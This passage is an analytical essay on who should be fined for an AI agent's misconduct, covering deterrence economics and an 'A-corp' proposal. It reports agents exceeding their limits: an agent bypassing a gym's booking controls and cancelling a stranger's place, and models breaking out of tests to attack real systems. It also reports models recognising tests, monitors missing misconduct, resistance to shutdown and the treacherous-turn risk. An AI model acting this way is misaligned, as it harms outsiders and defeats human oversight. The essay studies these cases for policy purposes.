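# Who Should Be Penalised for an AI Agent's Misconduct: the Agent, the Deployer or the Developer

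## The three possible targets and what a penalty is for

An AI agent is an AI system that is given a goal and chooses and takes actions in the world to reach it. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text for a person to act on, an agent can place an order, move money or change a database record itself, because someone has given the underlying model tools and some freedom in using them. When an agent breaks the law or harms someone, a state that wants to punish or deter can aim a fine at the agent itself, at whoever put it to work, or at the company that built the model. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes responsibility for an agent's actions as unsettled in the United States. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also calls liability for autonomous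 AI an open legal question.

### A place in a fitness class

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man, identified only as Andrew, who had asked an AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The fullest retelling is Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use websites, calendars, email and payment services. The agent allegedly got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead.

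Andrew then asked whether the agent could also move him up a waiting list. The booking software apparently did not check whether the person cancelling a place held it. The agent tried cancelling the place of the stranger at the head of the list, which worked, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it could not.

Nearly all of this comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and many readers doubted him for that reason. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and intelligence agency, issued advice a day later, but it relied on the ABC's report. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the agent bumping someone from the class, while the Directorate and Information Age both describe a waiting list. The case is still useful because the question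 of who held which controls does not depend on every detail being right.

### Who controlled what

The developer is the company that trains the model on which an agent runs. In this case, that was apparently Anthropic. Information Age and The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* both name Claude, though Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, noted that the precise model was never specified. The deployer is the company or person that puts an agent to work and sets its task, permissions and supervision; some lawyers call this party the "operator". The user is the person who gives a deployed agent an instruction. Andrew was the user, and since he seems to have run OpenClaw himself, he was also the deployer.

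Commercial services usually separate those two roles. A company runs the booking agent and its customers type the requests.

| What someone controls | Fitness-class case | A company offering a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Anthropic, by most accounts | Developer |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any request) | OpenClaw's defaults, which Andrew could change | Deployer |
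| Tools and permissions | OpenClaw supplied the tools, Andrew granted the access | Deployer |
| Monitoring | Andrew, and Anthropic so far as it watches the use of its model | Deployer, and the developer where the model runs on its servers |
| The request | Andrew | User |

Training affects how readily a model will exploit a flaw it finds. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to exploit such flaws. If he is right, developers can do a good deal to reduce such conduct, and some already have. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, focused more on OpenClaw, which in her view gives a model tools and multi-step planning without strong guardrails.

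OpenClaw's makers fit neither role, since they trained no model and did not put Andrew's agent to work. A law that imposes duties only on developers and deployers will leave out such suppliers. Axios lists others who might share responsibility, such as the cloud provider that hosts a model. The gym's software supplier also played a part, because it left the security hole open. The Signals Directorate accordingly advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a human approve their actions. It also advised organisations that develop online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly.

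The user of an agent may never see its system prompt. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that a company has configured, through the system prompt and the choice of tools, to favour retailers who share revenue with the company. The article calls that company a developer, but under the definitions above it is a deployer unless it also trained the model. A customer of such a service controls very little beyond the request.

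Sometimes one company is both the developer and the deployer. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* recounts. OpenAI had trained the model and was also running it, so there was no separate deployer to penalise.

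Courts may assign responsibility differently again. *The Perp Walk* (Neely, 2026) describes an appeals ruling in *Amazon v Perplexity*, a US dispute over a shopping agent that acted for a customer. For one computer-access claim, the court treated the customer, not the company that provided the agent, as the party accessing Amazon's site. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, so it is weak support for any general rule, but it does mean that a provider with most of the practical control can fall outside a statute about "access".

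### Penalties and damages

A penalty is money that a party pays, usually to the state, as punishment or deterrence, while damages compensate a victim for a loss. One act can lead to both. For example, the main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, carries criminal and civil liability, as Alston & Bird (2026) note in an advisory on rogue agents.

The stranger on the waiting list shows why the difference between damages and penalties matters. A lost place in a queue for a gym class is worth a few dollars at most, so nobody hires a lawyer over it, and the stranger may not know why the place disappeared. If damages were the only sanction, the expected cost to Andrew, Anthropic and everyone else would be about zero, however many agents did the same thing. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue, and a legislature can set a penalty above the loss in a single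 case, for instance to make up for cases that nobody catches.

Damages still influence behaviour. A company that expects to pay victims has a reason to test its product before release, which is Axios's main argument for liability. A regulator setting a penalty should therefore treat the damages the company will already pay as part of the deterrent.

### Strict liability, negligence and intent

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, whereas under negligence it pays only if it didn't. If the gym had sued Andrew for negligence, the two sides would have argued about whether a reasonable person lets an agent act on a third party's system without approving each step. If it had sued Anthropic, they would have argued about training and testing. Under strict liability, those arguments would mostly be irrelevant, and the court would decide whether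 there was harm and whether the defendant's agent or model caused it.

The two rules also create different incentives. Suppose a court decides that reasonable care, for a company running a booking agent, means logging every action and requiring approval for cancellations. Under negligence, a company that does both pays nothing for the break-ins that still happen, so it has little financial reason to look for further precautions or run fewer agents. Under strict liability, it pays for those break-ins too, so it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including those no court has thought of. But it also pays for harm that nobody could have prevented at a sensible cost, and some useful services may close as a result.

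Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms about reasonable practice are still forming. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Fault may also be easier to prove than the opacity of the models suggests. Anat Lior of Drexel University, also speaking to Axios, compared such cases to a self-driving car running a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software.

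The unpredictability of agents is a harder problem for negligence, which usually covers only foreseeable harm. Herbosch (2025) observes in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars think existing liability rules are inadequate because models are opaque and hard to predict. But the exact misconduct need not be foreseeable. Few people could have guessed that an agent would cancel a stranger's place as an experiment, but it was public knowledge by August 2026 that agents sometimes get around access controls, and a developer or deployer can test for this. Jeannie Paterson, an Australian law professor, similarly says that a deployer can be liable for foreseeable harm it never intended, according to a summary in AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*.

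Criminal penalties often require more than carelessness. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* sets out the offence in Australia's Criminal Code of unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, points out that a prosecutor must prove that a person intended the unauthorised access or modification, which could be difficult where an AI model acted of its own accord. Andrew asked for a better place in a queue, so a prosecutor would have to show that he meant the agent to get it by breaking in.

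The Australian government is now working to close this gap, prompted by a more serious incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance system. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced safety and security standards for frontier AI developers and a regulator able to enforce significant penalties against them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

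Criminal liability is less clear. Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, quotes the criminal lawyer Avinash Singh, who says that no current offence covers harm an AI causes without human intent or negligence, and that the reforms would fill the gap with a "failure to prevent" offence for companies or individuals. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports only that the government is considering this offence. So Australia may yet penalise deployers as well, and perhaps people like Andrew.

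### Blame, compensation and changed behaviour

People who argue about the right target are often answering different questions, one of which is who is to blame. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *We don't need to panic about AI*, points out that when the Telstra and Optus phone networks failed and left Australians unable to reach emergency services, the public blamed the corporations and nobody blamed the computers. This is a good reason not to blame the agent. It helps less in choosing between the deployer and the developer, but if anything it favours blaming the deployer, since Telstra and Optus operated the systems that failed. In the title, however, Quiggin demands accountability from AI's creators.

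Others want to know who can pay a victim. The agent is ruled out here too, because it is not a legal person. Adrian McCullagh argues, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), that current AI systems cannot hold property or bear responsibility in their own right. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* concludes that liability has to move "upstream" to a recognised legal person. The developer is usually the legal person best able to pay, because it is the largest.

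If a penalty is meant to deter, we must also ask whose behaviour it will change and whether that change will prevent harm. Frankfurt Kurnit come close to this when they ask which human or company was in the best position to prevent the harm. But that party must also respond to the threat of a penalty.

The answers can point to different parties. Many people would blame Andrew, who asked his agent to jump a queue, which it did. Fining him would probably make him more careful with his agent, but other users would learn little unless they heard of the fine and thought their own agents might do the same. It is less natural to blame Anthropic, which had never heard of the gym, but a change in its training would affect everyone who runs an agent on the new model.

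Ability to pay can also be a poor guide to whom to penalise. Suppose Andrew had used an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own machine. Its developer might have plenty of money but no way to correct the copies already in use, so a penalty could affect only its next model.

Penalising a party because it is a convenient way to influence behaviour can reasonably be called unjust, especially when the penalty is criminal. A court must also apply the existing statute, whatever an economist would recommend. But fairness is mostly a reason to exclude targets, and does not show that fining one of the remaining parties would prevent break-ins.

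Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found a common pattern across dozens of breaches, in which humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means. Nobody knows in advance which particular act to forbid, so a penalty has to work mainly through the general controls in the table above, such as what the developer trains the model to refuse and what the deployer lets the agent access.

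### An invented example

An example with invented numbers makes the choice easier to reason about. One developer sells access to a model, and 1,000 deployers each run a booking agent on it. Each deployer's agent breaks into other companies' booking systems ten times a year. Each break-in does $50,000 of harm, far more than a place on a waiting list is worth, because the business may have to shut down its bookings, find the security hole and notify its customers. The authorities detect one break-in in four and trace it to the deployer.

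In total the agents commit 10,000 break-ins a year and do $500 million of harm. The authorities learn of 2,500 of them. The other 7,500, which do $375 million of harm, go undetected. The low detection rate is perhaps the most realistic part of the example, since the gym case is known mainly because Andrew talked to a reporter.

A single deployer has only ten break-ins a year, which cause $500,000 of harm, and two or three of them are detected. Halving its own rate would prevent five break-ins, while the developer would prevent 5,000 by halving the rate for the model. This difference seems to strongly favour fining the developer, but the example does not yet include what either would have to spend, or whether the developer can reduce the rate at all without knowing what each deployer has connected the agent to.

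## Testing whether a penalty can change a party's behaviour

A fine changes what a company does only if the change costs less than the fines it avoids. For any party that a legislator or court might fine over an agent's misconduct, four questions help to settle whether that is so:

1. Can the authorities trace the act to it?
2. Can it take a precaution that works?
3. Can it pay?
4. Does it bear the cost itself, or does someone else?

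A clear "no" to any of these questions means the fine will deter little, although it may still be a just punishment. But most answers are a matter of degree, and simple economics shows how much each one matters.

### What a fine is worth to one deployer

Take one of the 1,000 deployers in the invented example, whose booking agent breaks into ten systems a year and does $50,000 of harm each time. The deployer could require an employee to approve each of the agent's actions on another company's system beforehand. This costs $100,000 a year and cuts the break-ins from ten to four, which prevents $300,000 of harm, so it is clearly worth doing.

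Suppose the fine is $50,000, the same as the harm. The authorities catch one break-in in four, so each break-in costs the deployer $12,500 on average. Avoiding six saves $75,000, which is less than the approval step costs, so the deployer does nothing. If the fine is $200,000, each break-in costs $50,000 on average. Avoiding six then saves $300,000, so the deployer introduces the approval step.

The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which treats offenders as people who compare their gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. For the expected penalty to equal the harm, the fine has to be the harm divided by the chance of detection. Here that is $50,000 divided by one quarter, or $200,000.

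A fine of about $67,000 would have been enough to make the deployer add this approval step, but the regulator usually doesn't know what precautions cost. With a $200,000 fine, a break-in costs the deployer on average as much as it costs the victim, so the deployer has reason to buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no others. With a $400,000 fine, it would spend up to $100,000 to prevent a break-in that does $50,000 of harm. If a deployer that is caught also has to pay its victim $50,000 in damages, the right fine falls to $150,000.

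| Fine | Chance of detection | Average cost of a break-in to the deployer | Saved by avoiding six | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 4 | $12,500 | $75,000 | No |
| $200,000 | 1 in 4 | $50,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| $50,000 | 1 in 2 | $25,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 1 in 20 | $10,000 | $60,000 | No |

Catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more seems like a bad idea for AI agents, because offenders can hide and can run out of money. The approach follows from Becker's reasoning, since investigations are expensive and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. The deployer's calculation also depends on knowing roughly how often its agent breaks in. A company that has never looked at its agent's logs may not realise that preventing break-ins could save it money in fines.

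### Tracing an act to a person

The one-in-four chance is the chance that somebody notices a break-in multiplied by the chance that the authorities can then trace it to a deployer. Suppose each is one in two. Better identification of agents can improve only the second. If the authorities could trace every break-in that somebody noticed, the overall chance would rise to one in two, and even the $50,000 fine would be enough, as the third row of the table shows.

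Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin" identity to mean a link between an AI's action and the human principal on whose behalf it acted. They illustrate how hard this link can be to establish with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The trail leads to an agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

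The trail in this story identifies a model and therefore its developer, but not who was giving the model instructions. Arbel and colleagues think a user's malice or mistake is a likelier explanation than an order from Anthropic. So the party that is easiest to trace may not be the one that could have prevented the act, and a regulator that always fines the developer identified in the log will sometimes fine the wrong company.

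The authorities also cannot count on much help from those who make or use agents. As Arbel and colleagues point out, makers and users all risk liability, so they would prefer their agents to be hard to trace. Higher fines strengthen that preference. In the last row of the table, the deployer has stopped keeping logs, which cuts the chance of detection to one in twenty. Even a $200,000 fine then does not make the approval step worth its cost to the deployer. This is a good reason to make record-keeping a separate duty and to penalise companies that have no logs to show.

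Arbel and colleagues compare thin identification to the Know Your Customer rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people to detect fraud and money laundering. A similar rule for agents might require companies that sell access to a model to verify their deployers' identities. The authorities could then start from the model and find the customer. The rule would help much less with open-weight models, since a deployer can run one without buying access to it.

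An agent ID would let the victim identify the deployer. When the agent contacted a booking system, it would present a credential naming its deployer, and the gym's software supplier could read the name in its own records. Arbel and colleagues mention *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, among the approaches that could solve the thin-identity problem. The credential would need to be hard to forge, because otherwise a careless deployer could use a competitor's name and the competitor would be fined instead.

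Registration would let a website check that the name behind a credential is real. The closest US bill is the *AI AGENT Act*. According to the summary from Senator Warner's office, the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, and agents would have to make clear to other companies' websites that they have valid authorisation. NIST, the national standards agency, would identify authentication standards. The bill is mainly meant to promote competition and protect consumers, and the summary describes no scheme for tracing harm or fining anyone. An investigator could still use the registry if it recorded the deployer as well as the maker of the product.

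IDs would work best on companies that want to stay in business and worst on fraudsters, who would leave them off. Websites could refuse agents without IDs, but this would also turn away some harmless users. Arbel and colleagues note that even an identified principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and that watching every decision an agent makes could cost more than the agent is worth. They therefore also want a "thick" identity, which would let the law sanction agents themselves.

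### Who can prevent the harm, and how cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. Lawyers now call this party the cheapest cost avoider. In the example, the deployer spends just under $17,000 for each break-in that the approval step prevents. If another party could prevent the same break-ins for $5,000 each, making the deployer do it would be wasteful.

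Courts rarely know these figures. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier test: asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. With AI agents, no one party is obviously in that position. A deployer knows which systems its agent can reach and what a mistake there would cost. The developer knows more about how the model behaves in general and can compare its conduct across many customers.

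One incident gives some evidence about what each party can do. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cyber-security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to compromise a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

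The Institute was the deployer here. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute uses such permissive conditions to find out what models can do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the Institute had not instructed the models to avoid the internet.

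Cutting the internet connection would have protected outsiders however the model behaved. It would also have made the test less realistic, but the Institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default. A deployer still has to check that the connection is off. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude during tests that it had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it.

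Instructions are a less reliable precaution, and some work much better than others. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the worst run, stopped it shortly before the harmful act and continued it many times in a simulation. They edited the summary the model used to track its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in only three of 25 samples.

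A plain prohibition worked far better than giving the model facts from which it might have drawn the right conclusion. This is mildly encouraging for deployers, who can write prohibitions with little effort, but a 12% failure rate is high for anything serious. A general rule, such as a list of the only systems the agent may touch, would also cover acts that nobody foresaw, and it would work better if the software enforced the list.

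Asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable is no substitute for testing what it does. Mythos 5 often continued in situations where it said, when researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Five other models showed the same inconsistency, though in some it nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the question.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. Later Anthropic models did so far less often: 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. If those numbers reflect how the models behave in ordinary use, a developer can eliminate nearly all such attempts.

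The fall in misconduct on tests may not reflect better behaviour. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) in only 2% of runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the fall is due to better behaviour and how much to better recognition of tests. A regulator that based fines on test results would have the same problem, since a developer could reduce its fines with a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Fines for real incidents avoid this problem but depend on someone finding the incidents.

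Newer models are not always safer. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because when GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason in their recorded reasoning was a practical obstacle. The later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If a model holds back mainly because of practical obstacles, the safety of outsiders may depend mostly on the obstacles its deployer puts in place.

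Both parties had a precaution available. The Institute's was more certain to work in this test, but Anthropic's could also have protected people well beyond it. Either party could also have used monitoring, but Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of the separate incidents Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

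### Care and activity

The deployer chooses how carefully to use its agent and also how much to use it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, separated these two decisions in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), calling them the level of care and the level of activity. Here the approval step is part of the level of care, and the number of bookings the agent attempts is the level of activity.

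With the approval step, the agent still breaks into four systems a year and does $200,000 of harm. Suppose the service is worth $150,000 a year to the deployer after paying for approvals, and customers would lose little if it closed. The service then does more harm than good, even though the deployer is careful. A $200,000 fine for every detected break-in would cost the deployer $200,000 a year on average, so it would close the service or cut the riskiest bookings. If the fine applied only to deployers without an approval step, this deployer would pay nothing and keep running the service as before.

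In principle, a court could also find it negligent to run too many agents. Shavell points out that courts seldom do this, because they would have to work out how much the activity is worth to everyone involved. This matters for AI agents because their use is growing quickly. If the number of deployers triples and each takes reasonable care, the harm that such care doesn't prevent triples too.

A penalty can also lead deployers to run too few agents. Many agents produce benefits that their deployers can't charge for, and a deployer that pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit will run fewer of them than it should. A legislator who considers agents very useful to the public therefore has some reason to penalise deployers for failing to take precautions rather than for every incident.

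### Parties that cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the penalty. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that such a party has too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in a risky activity, because it ignores any liability beyond its assets.

Suppose the deployer is a small firm with assets of $120,000. The first $200,000 fine would take everything it has, so further fines would add nothing to its loss. If the authorities have a one-in-four chance of catching each break-in, the chance that they catch at least one of ten is about 94% (one minus 0.75 to the tenth power). Without the approval step, the firm therefore expects to lose about $113,000 a year. With it, there are only four break-ins, so the chance falls to 68% and the expected loss to about $82,000. The approval step saves the firm about $31,000 a year, compared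 with $300,000 for a company rich enough to pay every fine.

Raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay doesn't deter it further, since the firm has nothing more to lose. The rule of dividing harm by the chance of detection can produce fines this large. If a break-in did $50,000 of harm and the authorities caught only one in a hundred, the fine would have to be $5 million, which many small deployers and almost any private user couldn't pay. Better tracing helps because it makes a fine more likely and reduces the fine needed.

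Legislators could instead require deployers to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance, or require the approval step directly and inspect for it, so that the rule applies before anyone is harmed. They could also penalise a wealthier party that has some control over the poor one. Whichever they choose, they should expect some companies to become judgment-proof on purpose, for instance by running their agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

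### Who ends up bearing the cost

The party that pays a fine may get the money back. If an insurer reimbursed 80% of every fine, the approval step would save our deployer $60,000 instead of $300,000, which is less than the $100,000 it costs. The insurer could restore the incentive by charging less to deployers with an approval step, but only if it could check that the employee reads the requests. Some jurisdictions don't let companies insure against fines because insurance weakens this incentive.

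Contracts can also shift the cost of a penalty. A deployer might require its supplier to reimburse any fine, or a large developer's standard terms might require deployers to reimburse the developer's fines. This is fairly harmless when the cost ends up with a party that can prevent the break-ins, and the two companies may know better than a court which of them can. It defeats the penalty's purpose when the cost ends up with whoever had the least bargaining power, or with a firm that could never pay.

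A fine still gives a deployer a reason to prevent break-ins even if, as people often object, it passes the fine on to its customers. A deployer that raises its prices still saves $50,000, on average, for each break-in it avoids, and competitors with fewer break-ins can charge less. If the whole industry becomes more expensive because its agents do a lot of damage, customers will use those agents less.

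A fine on a public body may only move money within the state. A British fine on the AI Security Institute would have done this, with taxpayers covering any shortfall. Its managers might have minded the embarrassment of a fine, but they had already been embarrassed, and they changed their testing practice without one.

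## Penalising the agent itself

No court can fine an AI agent today, because an agent is not a legal person and owns nothing that the state could take. A legislature could change both facts. Arbel and colleagues argue that it should, and they propose in detail how to do it.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

The argument for penalising the agent itself starts from the fact that people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves. Someone who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading wants it to pick the venue, draw up the guest list and deal with clashing dates. Checking every choice would take up the time that the agent saves. The agent's behaviour depends on its training, its system prompt, the request and whatever it comes across during the task, so neither the developer nor the deployer can fully predict it. The agent may therefore do harm even if both take reasonable care.

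Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the killings or could easily have prevented them. But a legal system that could punish only Walmart would leave out the employee, who knew about the plan and could have prevented the killings simply by not carrying them out.

The booking agent in the invented example may be in a similar position. Its deployer spends nearly $17,000 for each break-in that the approval step prevents, whereas the agent could avoid a break-in by reporting that the class is full. On cost alone, the agent looks like an excellent target for a penalty, but penalising it makes sense only if it has something to lose and the prospect of losing it changes what the agent does.

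The authorities would also have to know what counts as "the agent". Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, the authorities have to punish both, because otherwise Anna will accept the blame while Betty keeps misbehaving.

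AI agents make it much harder to identify what to penalise. One task may involve several companies' models and dozens of copies that exist for a few minutes, and nobody can tell from outside which of them share a goal. "Thick" identity would mean grouping these models and copies into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty on a unit affects whatever made the decision.

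### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues don't try to do this sorting themselves. They propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which they expect to do it as a by-product. It would work like this:

1. A person sets up the company, and a public register records that person as its owner.
2. The company receives a digital certificate with a secret cryptographic key, and the owner gives the key to an AI manager.
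3. The manager spends the company's money, makes its contracts and settles its lawsuits, signing each act with the key. Banks and suppliers check the signature against the register. Without a valid signature, the company has legally done nothing.
4. The manager can issue narrower credentials to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100.
5. If one of those AIs does harm while using the company's credentials, the company is liable. It cannot plead that the AI exceeded its instructions.

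Every signature leads back to a human owner, so the scheme would help with tracing. More ambitiously, Arbel and colleagues claim it would also give AIs a reason to obey the law. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If the A-corp owns the money that pays for the computing power, a fine makes the agent's goal harder to reach. They call this the resource constraint thesis. It assumes only that an agent can work out that a poorer company will achieve less, not that it fears a fine.

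The same reasoning is supposed to produce thick identity. Suppose one copy of Claude holds an A-corp's key and has been told to book a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, told to book one to Copenhagen, asks for access. If the first copy hands over full control, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight. So the first copy has reason to give the second a narrow job, such as comparing prices for the drive to the airport, and to share full control only with AIs it is confident have the same goal.

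Some managers will get this wrong, and their companies will waste money, lose out to competitors and eventually run out of computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to act as though they had one coherent set of goals. The authorities could then fine an A-corp without knowing how many AIs are inside it, much as they can fine a bank without counting its staff.

They don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian can't choose which company's AI is driving the car that hits them, and some buyers and sellers would rather stay anonymous. The law should therefore eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to check their credentials.

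### Objections to the A-corp

One objection to penalising an AI agent is that it treats software as if it were human. Fines work on people partly because they frighten and hurt them, and AIs may have no such feelings. Arbel and colleagues reply that only behaviour matters. Even *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, and we can predict this without a theory of bacterial consciousness.

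This reply seems right but incomplete, because a fine matters to an agent only if the agent has a goal that outlasts the offence. If a booking agent's task ends once it has booked the class, it loses nothing when its company runs out of money a month later. The proposal therefore suits an agent that manages a warehouse for years much better than one that runs a single errand, and the gym case was closer to an errand.

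Another worry is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. An A-corp would give such an AI money early on. Arbel and colleagues answer that it would seek resources anyway, and that registered assets are at least visible and open to confiscation. They also argue that a legal way to grow rich would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from an orderly economy would have reason to help defend it. These points are reasonable for an AI that wants to trade, but less reassuring for one that has already moved its assets out of the state's reach.

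The last objection is that A-corps might gradually accumulate most of the economy. They reply that the profits from automation will go somewhere anyway, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments can tax A-corps and voters can restrict them. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would go further and ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mainly be useful for crime.

The most important difficulty for deterrence, raised in a footnote, is that the human owner can take the A-corp's assets out as dividends and wind it up. Arbel and colleagues respond that the owner of a profitable A-corp might leave some money for the AI's own projects, as a kind of salary. But the AI would then have something to lose only as long as the owner left the money there.

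### What an agent has to lose

Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that liability cannot deter an AI agent. Human agents such as lawyers and brokers stay loyal partly because they could lose their reputation, income or freedom if they didn't. An AI agent has none of these to lose. It follows rules that other people impose through training, safety filters, system prompts and instructions.

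Agents lack assets under current law, and the A-corp would change that. An A-corp could also build up a reputation, since its registered identity would last even as the AIs inside it changed. It is less clear that agents would look after their assets. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which a model's computing use on the same coding task varied by up to 30 times between runs, and leading models underestimated their own use. They also describe an agent that started background processes with no stopping condition. It correctly identified the risk when asked about it in the abstract, but did nothing about the processes it had already started. An agent with its own budget might be more careful, but the behaviour in these examples is not what the resource constraint thesis would lead us to expect.

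Lemley and Casey (2019) made a related argument in *Remedies for Robots*, before language-model agents were in use. Robots generally have no money, and money affects a robot's behaviour only if someone designs it to. A surgical robot might be designed to maximise the success of operations, and a parole algorithm to minimise reoffending. To deter such a machine with a fine, someone has to convert the expected fine into the quantity the machine optimises. Usually only a company that designs, trains, owns or operates the machine would do this, so the law can influence the machine only by influencing the company.

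Lemley and Casey also expected robots to weigh the penalty for breaking a law against the consequences of obeying it. A programmer could forbid a self-driving car ever to run a red light, but then the car would stay still even if a truck was about to hit it. In practice, the programmer will program in a penalty for running the light and let the car weigh it against other harms. The car then behaves like the "bad man" described by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when breaking it would leave him worse off.

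Part of this is out of date. A prompt can describe a fine to a language model, so nobody has to code it in as a number. Experiments described later in this section also show that not all models behave like Holmes's bad man. But the point about companies doesn't depend on the technology, as a simple case shows.

### An account with $5,000 in it

Suppose the deployer in the invented example puts its booking agent into an A-corp with a balance of $5,000. The agent breaks into a gym's system and causes $50,000 of harm. The authorities detect the break-in and impose the $200,000 fine.

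The copy of the model that broke in may have stopped running minutes later. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are the same in every other deployer's agent. It is unclear whether an AI would try to protect the running copy or the weights. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which several models resisted shutdown more when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy, which suggests that the existence of other copies affects how some models behave. The A-corp makes it unnecessary to settle this question because the state fines the account that all the copies use, and deleting the copy that broke in doesn't avoid the fine.

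The state takes the $5,000, and the other $195,000 goes unpaid. The deployer then decides whether to refill the account. If the agent is worth more than $5,000 to the deployer, it will put in another $5,000 and the agent will carry on as before. If not, it can close the company, and perhaps open a new one with the same model and instructions. Arbel and colleagues think registration and capital costs would discourage people from creating too many A-corps, but those costs would have to be substantial to stop this.

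In both cases, the deployer loses the money. It makes the same calculation as for a direct fine, but the fine is much smaller. The table assumes that the deployer refills the account after each fine and that the authorities still detect one break-in in four.

| Balance in the agent's account | Average cost of a break-in to the deployer | Saved by avoiding six | Worth $100,000 for the approval step? |
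|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $125 | $750 | No |
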